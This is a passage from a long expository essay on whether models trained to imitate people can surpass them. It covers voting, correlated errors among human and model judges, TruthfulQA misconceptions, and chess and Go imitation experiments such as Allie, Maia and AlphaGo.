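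Some cases involve more than selection. Cunningham cites a study in which GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up about 0.02 per cent of its training text, or 35 million words. He infers that it can answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could, because it learned the facts from text in other languages, but nobody has checked whether any Catalan speaker knows the answers. A model can also write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show, which he doubts any person could do unaided. Both examples combine abilities that people have separately, as in skill generalization.

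### Learning from what people prefer

Cunningham mentions another researcher, Samuel Bowman, who gives two reasons why language models can outperform people. Models train on far more text than anybody could read. Developers also train them to produce responses people find helpful, which involves human judgement but not copying, since nobody needs to write such responses first.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this approach. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict which one they would choose, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to produce summaries that the second model scored highly. Readers preferred this system's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The study also included models that only imitated human summaries. Readers preferred the summaries from one of these to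 the human-written versions 43 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a model a tenth of its size that had learned from comparisons.

Comparisons can make a model better than its human writers because recognising good work is easier than producing it. If a writer produces an excellent summary one time in ten, a reader who can tell which summaries are excellent will find at least one among 20 drafts 88 per cent of the time. This works even if the writer could have written every draft.

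Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) make a similar case in *Llama 2*, about a family of models from Meta. They found that the responses people wrote for training varied a lot in quality, and argued that a model that copies these responses can't write better than the most skilled of those people. They thought people agreed more when comparing two responses. The proofs about averaging show that an imitator can in fact beat its best demonstrator, by dropping that person's errors when the others don't share them. But the limit is a reasonable rule for open-ended writing, where two people seldom produce the same text and so there is rarely a majority answer.

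The comparisons can also come from a language model, as in a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues that Cunningham cites. Readers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 79 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained on human comparisons. His caution about what the human summarizers were aiming at applies to this study too.

### What a clean test would need

The chess experiment worked because Zhang and colleagues controlled the training data, knew the players' ratings and could measure the model's strength in games. A similar test for language would start with a base model that had learned only from human writing. Such a model is harder to get than it used to be, because web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text, and a model that imitates this text picks up the effects of the chatbots' reward training.

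The researchers would also have to know who wrote the relevant text and how good each author was. For example, they could train a model on weather forecasters' written forecasts, without showing it the actual weather, and then compare it with the same forecasters on new days, giving both the same information. They would need to be careful with the model's general pretraining data too, since it might include weather records or the work of better forecasters.

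Finally, success has to be measured against something outside the group, such as the next day's rainfall. The researchers would need to fix the temperature and the number of votes in advance, because picking the settings that score best on the test gives the model information about the right answers. Karan and Du, for instance, chose a power of 4 because it worked best, although accuracy changed little above 2.

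## Errors that people share, which averaging cannot remove

Suppose 60 per cent of the people who write about goldfish say the fish forget everything within seconds, while the other 40 per cent say, correctly, that goldfish can remember things for months. A model that imitates these writers perfectly will repeat the myth 60 per cent of the time when sampled at temperature 1. It will repeat it 69 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, 98 per cent of the time at 0.1, and every time under greedy sampling.

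Popular myths therefore have the same effect as the traps in the earlier chess example. Each one lowers the plurality ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right.

### What a hundred correlated judges are worth

The effect is easiest to measure with numerical estimates. Suppose n people make equally noisy estimates, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their total is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives

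variance of the average = σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding people shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With r at 0.3 and a hundred people, the bracket equals 0.307, so the crowd does about as well as three independent people would (1/0.307 is 3.3). The table gives this equivalent number for other crowds.

| Number of judges | No correlation | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
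| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, however large the crowd.

Here, correlation means that people guess too high together on some questions and too low together on others. They may also share a bias b, which pushes every estimate the same way on every question. The average squared error of the crowd's answer is then

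b² + σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n].

If people guess the weight of parcels with a standard deviation of 10 pounds and tend to guess 5 pounds too low, one person's average squared error is 125. Averaging the guesses of a hundred people reduces it to 26 if their errors are independent, but only to 55.7 if their errors are correlated (r = 0.3). Averaging more guesses can't reduce it below 25, the square of the bias. Someone who weighed a few parcels could measure the bias and subtract it from later guesses. The correlated errors are harder to correct because they change from parcel to parcel.

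*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

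People's errors seem to overlap less than the models' do. On this dataset and two others, Kohli estimates that the human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That number can't exceed 1/r, so r, the correlation between people, must be below 0.25 on all three datasets, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But this comparison understates how much people's errors overlap, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as right.

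### A test built from misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) directly tested whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. The researchers wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a myth, superstition or conspiracy theory. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the model's training text. The models answered in their own words under greedy sampling, and the researchers marked the answers. The table shows the results for four sizes of GPT-3.

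| Parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A person with internet access gave true answers 94 per cent of the time.

The larger models gave fewer true answers, but they hadn't lost knowledge that the small ones had. The small models gave more vague replies and more answers of "I have no comment", which counted as true. When asked about breaking a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest said that it brings seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, but the share of definite, false answers rose more.

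The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions could have exaggerated the trend. They tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept 437 after discarding those it consistently got right. But another family of models, which they had not used for this filtering, also became less truthful with size. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. For example, the largest GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops instead, it answered that they can be used for cleaning floors.

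Lin and colleagues tested four families of models, and on a quarter of the questions the largest model from every family gave a false and informative answer.

The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. The trend soon reversed in models that developers had fine-tuned on human preferences or connected to a web search. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest on the test. Even base models seem to improve with size, although they score well below chatbots of similar general ability. Later training therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

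Critics have found flaws in the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could pick the right option up to 79.6 per cent of the time without seeing the question. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be right. The test's makers responded with a version that has only two options per question, and found that models ranked much as before. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that can also pick the true answer in this version without seeing the question, using six surface features. It is right 68.9 per cent of the time. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 per cent of the false ones.

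These flaws don't affect the GPT-3 results in the table, because those models wrote their own answers. But the flaws weaken the evidence that later models improved, much of which comes from multiple-choice tests.

The test also shows that a falsehood can be common in text without being a common belief. Few adults think that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but people who write about broken mirrors often mention the superstition. A model trained to imitate text learns how often people write something, whether or not they believe it.

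### Models that repeat each other's mistakes

If models pick up errors from similar text, different models should make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

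| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column is calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting. Some wrong options attract anyone with partial knowledge of the subject, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than the column shows.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. The trend may arise merely because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and hard questions have one especially tempting wrong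 answer. Goel and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

These figures do not measure human error alone, because some of the agreement between models must come from how developers build and train them. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. People have no beliefs about such strings, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

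Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 30 per cent of false claims and r is 0.36. Both then accept 16.6 per cent. Cutting r to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5 per cent, while halving each model's error rate lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

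Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models, mainly by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was lower for pairs from different families (0.26) than for pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8 per cent. With another method, that share was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent.

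### Polling models for a consensus

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether polling makes answers more truthful when they can't be checked. They asked five models yes-or-no questions from four tests, covering common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. None of the five ways they combined the votes consistently beat a single answer.

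Voting helped on some tests and hurt on others. When one model voted over its own answers, its accuracy on the factual questions rose from 74 to 80 per cent. Another model's accuracy on the expert questions fell from 12 to 9 per cent, but there were only 35 of these questions, so the drop could be chance. The expert questions, on which tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent, came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had kept questions that leading models failed. They can therefore be used to test how voting affects accuracy on questions that fool models, but not to estimate how common such questions are.

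Polling seems likely to work worst on yes-or-no questions, because everyone who is mistaken gives the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take the opposite view, calling such questions the most favourable setting for polling. In competition mathematics, wrong answers can vary more, and polling does better. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 solutions from one strong model and used the agreement of other models to choose among them. On the benchmark where this helped most, it was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for a vote among the 12 solutions.

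A group's vote can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the average model in a group answered 65.5 per cent of questions correctly, a plurality vote 78.1 per cent and the best model 84.7 per cent. The vote therefore met only the weaker of Cunningham's two standards, as was also the case with Goldberg's psychologists.

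Choosing among several models' answers cannot help on a question that they all get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that such questions made up 5.2 per cent of MATH-500 for a group of 17 models, while a group of 52 models had none among 130 graduate-level science questions. The science questions are multiple-choice, however, so at least one of the 52 models could easily be right by luck.

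Discussion doesn't reliably fix shared errors either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models discussed factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed on false ones.

### Who is wrong, and who does the writing

Whether a model learns a common misconception depends on who writes about the subject as well as how many people believe it. The invented figures below show three different cases.

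| | People who know the answer | Text that gives the right answer | Greedy imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are wrong, but specialists write most of the text | 10% | 70% | Right |
| The people who write most are wrong | 60% | 20% | Wrong |
| Everyone is wrong | 0% | 0% | Wrong |

Many people think antibiotics cure colds, but doctors and health agencies write much of the text about antibiotics. A model that imitates this text gets the answer right through skill selection, and lowering the sampling temperature helps.

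Cunningham's astrology example belongs to the second case, because believers write most of the text about star signs. The right answer is in the data, but greedy sampling discards it.

In 1950, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and researchers did not establish until 1956 that the number is 46. A model trained on the biology textbooks of 1950 would output 48 at practically any temperature, because the textbooks all made the same error.

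### Giving the experts more weight

When specialists wrote only a minority of the training text, giving their text more weight can lead a model to the right answer, provided that something identifies which text is theirs. This is unnecessary when they wrote most of it.

One simple approach is to ask the model to answer as an expert would. Lin and colleagues tried this with a prompt that introduced a Professor Smith, who researches every answer carefully, avoids common myths and says "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The largest GPT-3's share of true answers rose from 20 to 58 per cent, but its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent, so most of the gain came from declining to answer.

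Researchers can also learn whom to trust from questions with known answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a program that combined several models' answers in this way reached 60.3 per cent, against 52.2 per cent for a majority vote and 55.6 per cent for the best single model. The test sets were small, and the program needed correct answers, which a pure imitator never gets. Kohli found much less room for improvement, as weighting the nine judges by their accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and one whose judges were independent, even when the correct answers were available.

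Without known answers, the weights have to come from something else, such as how often each person agrees with the others. This works when mistakes are scattered, since people who are usually right will usually agree. But when most people share a misconception, this method gives them the most weight.

No choice of weights can correct an error that everyone shares. If every textbook gives the answer 48, so does any weighted vote among them. Averaging numerical estimates can produce an answer that nobody gave, but if every estimate is too high, so is every weighted average.

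### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a way to find an informed minority without knowing who belongs to it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through it with illustrative numbers. Suppose 80 per cent of people say yes and predict that 95 per cent of everyone will say yes. The other 20 per cent know the right answer, and they predict that 80 per cent will say yes because they expect others to be fooled. The average prediction is

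0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Eighty per cent of people answer "yes" and 20 per cent answer "no". People had predicted that only 8 per cent would answer "no", so the method selects "no" even though most people answered "yes".

The method works only if the people who are wrong overestimate how many others agree with them. If they had predicted that 75 per cent would say yes, the average prediction would have been 76 per cent. "Yes" would then have been the surprisingly popular answer, and the method would have given the same wrong answer as the majority.

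Prelec and colleagues proved that their method finds the truth under certain conditions, including that some people have access to the right answer. The method can therefore find a right answer that only a minority gives, but it cannot help when everyone is wrong. If every biologist in 1950 had said that humans have 48 chromosomes, and a few had predicted some dissent, 48 would have been more popular than predicted and the method would have chosen it.

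Another problem for an ordinary imitator is that its training text contains many answers but few explicit predictions about other people's answers. Some writers do supply both, such as those who introduce an answer with "contrary to popular belief" and so predict that most people will disagree with it. A model could in principle learn that claims introduced this way are more likely to be true, but simple imitation gives it no reason to prefer them.

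Tests of the method on language models have been discouraging. Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code-review items and found the method about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that, on their 35 expert questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80 per cent of the time. Both papers suggest that groups of models lack what the method needs. Liu points to their shared training data, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that such groups rarely include a minority that knows the truth and expects the others to miss it.

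### Reasoning from premises and checking the world

People sometimes hold a false belief while knowing facts that contradict it. One question in *TruthfulQA* asks what would happen if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hit you. The largest GPT-3 model answered that it would kill you. But physics books explain that air resistance limits the speed of falling objects, and a penny is too light to fall fast enough to kill anyone. A model that reasons from these facts, which is a form of skill generalization, can reach the right answer even if most people who write about falling pennies get it wrong.

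Reasoning can correct an error that everyone makes, if the error conflicts with their other beliefs. Suppose everybody who writes about falling bodies agrees with Aristotle that heavy ones fall faster. Galileo's argument against this needs no experiment. If you tie a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier, so it should also fall faster. A model could discover this contradiction from text written entirely by people who hold the belief. Mathematics has the most room for such corrections because its answers follow from the premises.

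A model that only imitates people also learns its reasoning from them, so it may repeat their usual arguments for a common mistake. Kohli found that asking the nine judges to reason step by step did not make their errors independent. Reasoning also can't supply a missing fact. Biologists could not have deduced from what they believed in 1950 that human cells have 46 chromosomes; they had to count them again.

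Evidence from outside the model can correct errors that people share, but only if it is the right kind. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, did best among the early models tested on *TruthfulQA*. Searching helps when the right answer is somewhere online and the model has learned to prefer good sources. When everyone is wrong, a search finds sources that repeat the mistake. Correcting it takes a new measurement or experiment, or a program that tests whether an answer works.

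The training text may already contain some of the evidence needed to correct a shared error. If people recorded their observations accurately but drew the wrong conclusion, a model that predicts the observations could be right where they were all wrong. Cunningham gives the example of a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.

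## What happens when the demonstrators are already strong

Voting removes scattered mistakes but not shared ones, so an imitator has less to gain when its demonstrators rarely make scattered mistakes. Suppose that in 10 per cent of chess positions, all weak players choose the same wrong move. In the rest, each finds the right move two-thirds of the time and otherwise errs at random. Suppose also that masters all choose the same wrong move in 5 per cent of positions, and that elsewhere each makes a mistake about once in a hundred moves.

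| | Learning from weak players | Learning from masters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one demonstrator | 60% | 94% |
| Greedy imitator that copies perfectly | 90% | 95% |
| Greedy imitator that loses 4 points to copying errors | 86% | 91% |

A model that perfectly imitates weak players beats them by 30 points, while one that perfectly imitates masters beats them by only 1. A 4-point loss from copying errors still leaves the first model 26 points ahead of the weak players, but it puts the second 3 points behind the masters.

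Either effect could explain why ChessFormer 1500 and Maia 1900 failed to beat their demonstrators. Experiments with stronger players help to separate the two.

### Allie against grandmaster-level players

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band. Allie has 355 million parameters, about seven times as many as ChessFormer. Each game record starts with the two players' ratings, so users can ask for the moves of a player rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level.

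Several versions of Allie and the older Maia models played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The table shows each program's performance rating, the rating that would explain its results against those opponents.

| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Allie at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy Allie, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
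| Maia model closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie with the same amount of search on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search on difficult moves | 1196 | 2528 |

Besides testing the greedy version, the researchers set Allie to imitate players with its opponent's rating. At temperature 1, a perfect copy should play about as well as the people it copies. Allie came close to matching them at a rating of 1100, but fell 364 points short at 2500. A lack of scattered human mistakes would only stop the imitator from outplaying the people it copies, so the shortfall must come mainly from imperfect copying.

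Against players rated 2500, the greedy version of Allie and the version at temperature 1 imitated the same kind of player, so comparing them shows the effect of temperature. Greedy sampling added 124 points, which closed about a third of the gap and left Allie 240 points below its opponents. It lost 75 per cent of its games to players rated above 2400.

Even these ratings may overstate the programs' strength. The Maia model that played the strongest opponents learned from players rated in the 1900s, and its own Lichess blitz rating is below 1700. A player with that rating should score about 1 per cent against opponents rated above 2400, but Maia scored 12.5 per cent, perhaps because strong players took these games lightly.

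A larger network might not help much. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size only slightly improved its predictions of human moves, and concluded that the supply of human games was the main constraint.

Allie closed the gap by searching before each move, exploring an average of 50 continuations and estimating who was winning in each. Its performance rating against the strongest opponents was 2318 when it spread the search evenly over all moves, and 2528 when it concentrated the search on moves where it predicted that a person would think for longer. Allie learned to judge positions from the results of games, so this version doesn't purely imitate people. The researchers also set it to match its opponents, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have outperformed them.

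### AlphaGo's imitation network

In 2015 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. Its training began with imitation, when a network learned to predict moves from 28.4 million positions in games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Dan are the higher ranks in amateur Go, with larger numbers for stronger players. On the researchers' rating scale, one dan is worth about 230 points.

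| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Pachi, an older program ranked 2 dan | 1298 |
| AlphaGo's imitation network without search | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, an older program ranked 6 dan | 1929 |
| Imitation network with search, but no learning from self-play | 2416 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |
| Complete AlphaGo, running on many computers | 3140 |

Judging by its results against the two older programs, the imitation network played at about 3 or 4 dan, at least two ranks below the weakest players it learned from. This estimate is rough because the older programs' ranks were the highest they had ever reached online, and because the network won only 55 per cent of its games against Pachi, fewer than their ratings suggest. Even so, the network is unlikely to have been stronger than players ranked 6 to 9 dan.

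The researchers then trained a copy of the network for one day on games against earlier versions of itself, rewarding it for winning. It won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, an advantage of about 240 Elo points. Longer training by self-play can make a network much stronger. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* puts the network from KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, at the level of a top-100 European player when the network plays without search.

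Search also made the imitation network much stronger. The version rated 2416 used a second, faster imitation network to play many games to the end from the positions it was evaluating, then counted the wins for each side. That rating corresponds to about 7 or 8 dan, within the range of the demonstrators. Like Allie with search, the program needed the results of games, even though it learned only from human moves.

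Later bots that imitated human Go players seem to have stopped at a similar level. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* recalls that bots trained on KGS or professional games reached 4 or 5 dan without search. This agrees with AlphaGo's result, though it is not evidence from a controlled test.

### Mistakes of calculation

Predicting a strong player's moves is easier than playing as well as that player. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a Go network that predicted 55 per cent of expert moves, about as accurate as a 6-dan player. But Silver and colleagues report that it won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan. The network can lose a game because of a few of the moves it gets wrong.

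Those moves may be the ones that strong players find by calculation. According to KataGo's release notes, its human-imitation network predicts the moves of high-dan players less accurately because its predictions are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" means working out future moves. In chess, search improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

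Maia-3, the newest human-move predictor in chess, was introduced in *Chessformer* (2026) and predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves without search. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested what Maia-3 lacks when predicting the strongest players' moves. His program takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. For players rated above 3000, this reduced the prediction loss by 22 per cent. In their blitz games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.

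Even at this level, Maia-3's 16 candidate moves included the player's choice 99.7 per cent of the time, but Maia-3 is worse at choosing between them. The engine helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the player avoided it, which Carlson takes as evidence of human calculation. He found a similar pattern in Go.

Below a rating of 2800, the improvement was less than 1 per cent. Carlson had Stockfish evaluate almost none of these weaker players' blitz positions, so the result doesn't show that they hardly calculate. Players who secretly use an engine would also make its evaluations look useful, so he removed known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged. Predictions improved for 91 per cent of the 105 remaining players rated above 3000, which a few undetected cheats could not explain.

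Go imitators also struggle to capture what separates the best players. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) used KataGo's human-imitation network to estimate players' ranks. When the network imitated 7-dan players, the probabilities it gave to people's moves often failed to distinguish 8-dan from 9-dan players. Imitating 1-dan players worked better, because the strongest players choose moves that a 1-dan player would be unlikely to make.

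Limited calculation matters for voting because it tends to lead different players to the same mistake. Suppose an attractive move loses to a reply that players can see only by calculating eight moves ahead. Those who stop earlier play the move, and the rest avoid it. A model that imitates grandmasters by always playing their most common move will avoid the mistake every time if 60 per cent of them see the reply and agree on the best alternative, but will make it every time if only 20 per cent see the reply.

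The best player in the world probably loses most often in positions where few people can see far enough ahead. That player also makes some mistakes through tiredness or haste, which an imitator could still avoid. Similarly, in Goldberg's study, a formula derived from the best psychologist's ratings was more accurate than that psychologist.

### Copying a chess engine

A chess engine doesn't get tired, and its errors come mostly from the limits of its search and its evaluation of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used one, Stockfish, to teach a network that plays without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15.3 billion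 estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluation of every move, which is more information than pure imitation would provide. The network was still rated 2299 in a tournament, 412 points below Stockfish's 2711. They write that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning Stockfish.

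Against people, however, the network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895. Stockfish chose the move only when the network rated at least five moves as almost certain to win. The result still shows that a network can play at grandmaster level while choosing most of its moves without search. Allie was larger and also played blitz on Lichess, so neither its size nor its lack of search can fully explain why it performed at only 2260.

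The two networks had very different training data. A human game record contains one move for each position, while Stockfish's evaluations cover about thirty. When Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks, one trained on all the evaluations solved 83.3 per cent of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7 per cent for one trained only on Stockfish's best move. They attribute most of this difference to the amount of data. Masters' calculations may therefore be learnable in principle, but their games show only the final choice, and there are far fewer such games.

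Better network design can also reduce copying errors. *Chessformer* also describes networks built for playing strength. Unlike Maia-3, which learned from human games, they learned from games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search. On a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' network has 2299 points, the best of these networks scored 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it compared the predicted results of all legal moves. Since these networks didn't learn from human moves, their strength doesn't show how far imitating people can go.

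### Votes against world champions

People have also tested crowds against world champions with no model involved. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played and won a game against "the World", in which anyone could vote on the World's moves over the internet. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, played a similar game on the site Chess.com, and it ended in a draw.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 | A chess imitator's implicit vote |
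|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | More than 50,000 | About 143,000 | The players in its training data |
| Time for each move | 24 hours | 24 hours | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Discussion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advisers | Four young players | Mentors | None |
| Result | Kasparov won in 62 moves | Draw | Depends on the model |

The second game used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Participants debated each move before voting (Popular Science, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win (The Independent, *Epic 46-day chess match that pitted Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people*), but he couldn't exploit his small advantage (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*).

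In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS reports that Carlsen said the World had played "very, very sound chess" without choosing the most enterprising options. A plurality vote would tend to produce this style, because it drops unusual moves, both blunders and brilliant ideas. But a single draw is weak evidence that the World was as strong as Carlsen, because careful players often draw with somewhat stronger opponents.

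Discussion also lets a voter who finds the refutation of an attractive move post her analysis, which can persuade everyone else. An imitator's implicit vote doesn't allow this, because her move is just one vote against thousands in the model's training data. The advisers complicate matters further, since a crowd that follows a strong adviser may play only as well as the adviser. In 1999 the World usually followed the recommendations of Irina Krush, one of its four advisers.

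Voters also had a whole day to consider each move, and in 1999 some used chess programs. By 2025 a free engine on a phone could beat any human, and no organiser could reliably stop 143,000 people from consulting one. These games show what a large group can do with time, debate and perhaps computer help, but they are weak evidence about how well its members' first choices would do after averaging.

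### Is there a limit at the best human?

On one view, the gain from imitation is limited because voting can only bring out what the demonstrators were already trying to do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues interpret their chess result this way, and say it is no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning".

A bounded gain could still take a model slightly past the best human. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect imitator of the masters scored 95 per cent against their 94. If the masters were all equally skilled, the imitator would be better than every one of them. The bounded view rules out a large and growing lead, or a correct answer that no demonstrator would have given.

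This view predicts that the advantage will shrink as demonstrators improve. The results from ChessFormer, Maia, Allie and the network that copied Stockfish all fit that prediction. But copying errors would produce the same pattern even if many human mistakes remained to be removed. Allie's large shortfall at temperature 1 shows that such errors are substantial, so we can't tell from these experiments how small the gain from a perfect copy would be.

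The opposing view is that a model can beat its demonstrators in ways other than removing their errors. Interpolation and better priors, which Cunningham gives as examples, could take a model past even the top expert. If two leading scientists each know half of what is needed to solve a problem, a model that learned from both might solve it. This view predicts that imitators should keep outperforming top experts wherever those experts know different things, and that some of the imitators' correct answers will be new.

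So far, the best direct evidence for this comes from simulated demonstrators. In the experiment with invented facts, a model did better than guessing on two-step questions that none of its demonstrators could answer. Those demonstrators were far from top experts in a real field. Without search, neither Allie nor AlphaGo's imitation network outplayed the best people it learned from.

Chess and Go may be poor tests of whether a model can gain by combining different people's knowledge. Top players study each other's games, so they already share much of what they know, and they often lose because they didn't calculate far enough. A medical problem that requires facts from two specialities would be a better test.

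Asking for a higher skill level is another proposed way past the top expert. Allie represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, called "weak" and "strong":

γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

A rating of 500 gives the weak list, and 3000 gives the strong one. A rating of 3500 makes γ −0.2, so the input becomes 1.2 times the strong list minus 0.2 times the weak one. This extends the line from weak to strong beyond any human player. Maia-3 uses the same idea with end points of 0 and 5000, so it can accept a rating of 4000, which no person has.

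Setting a model to a high rating doesn't mean it can play at that level. Greedy Allie performed at only 2260 when set to 2500, a rating well within its training data. Carlson found that Maia-3 becomes less reliable near the top of the human range, even at predicting moves. In earlier experiments, performance also fell steeply when the requested score exceeded the best score in the data. Within the range of the data, conditioning on skill helps by keeping weaker players' moves out of the mixture.

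Researchers could test the bounded view among top players without training a network. They could ask fifty grandmasters to choose moves independently in the same thousand positions, then have a strong engine evaluate the choices. If the most popular moves were better on average than the best grandmaster's, averaging could still improve on individual players at that level. If an imitator scored higher than the popular moves by playing good moves that none of the fifty had chosen, that would be evidence for the opposing view.

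## When experts write the answer key

A chess engine can grade a grandmaster's moves because it plays better than any grandmaster. Most fields have no grader that outperforms the experts, so researchers score a model's answers against an answer key written by people. If the key contains mistakes, a model more accurate than those people loses marks wherever it correctly disagrees with the key.

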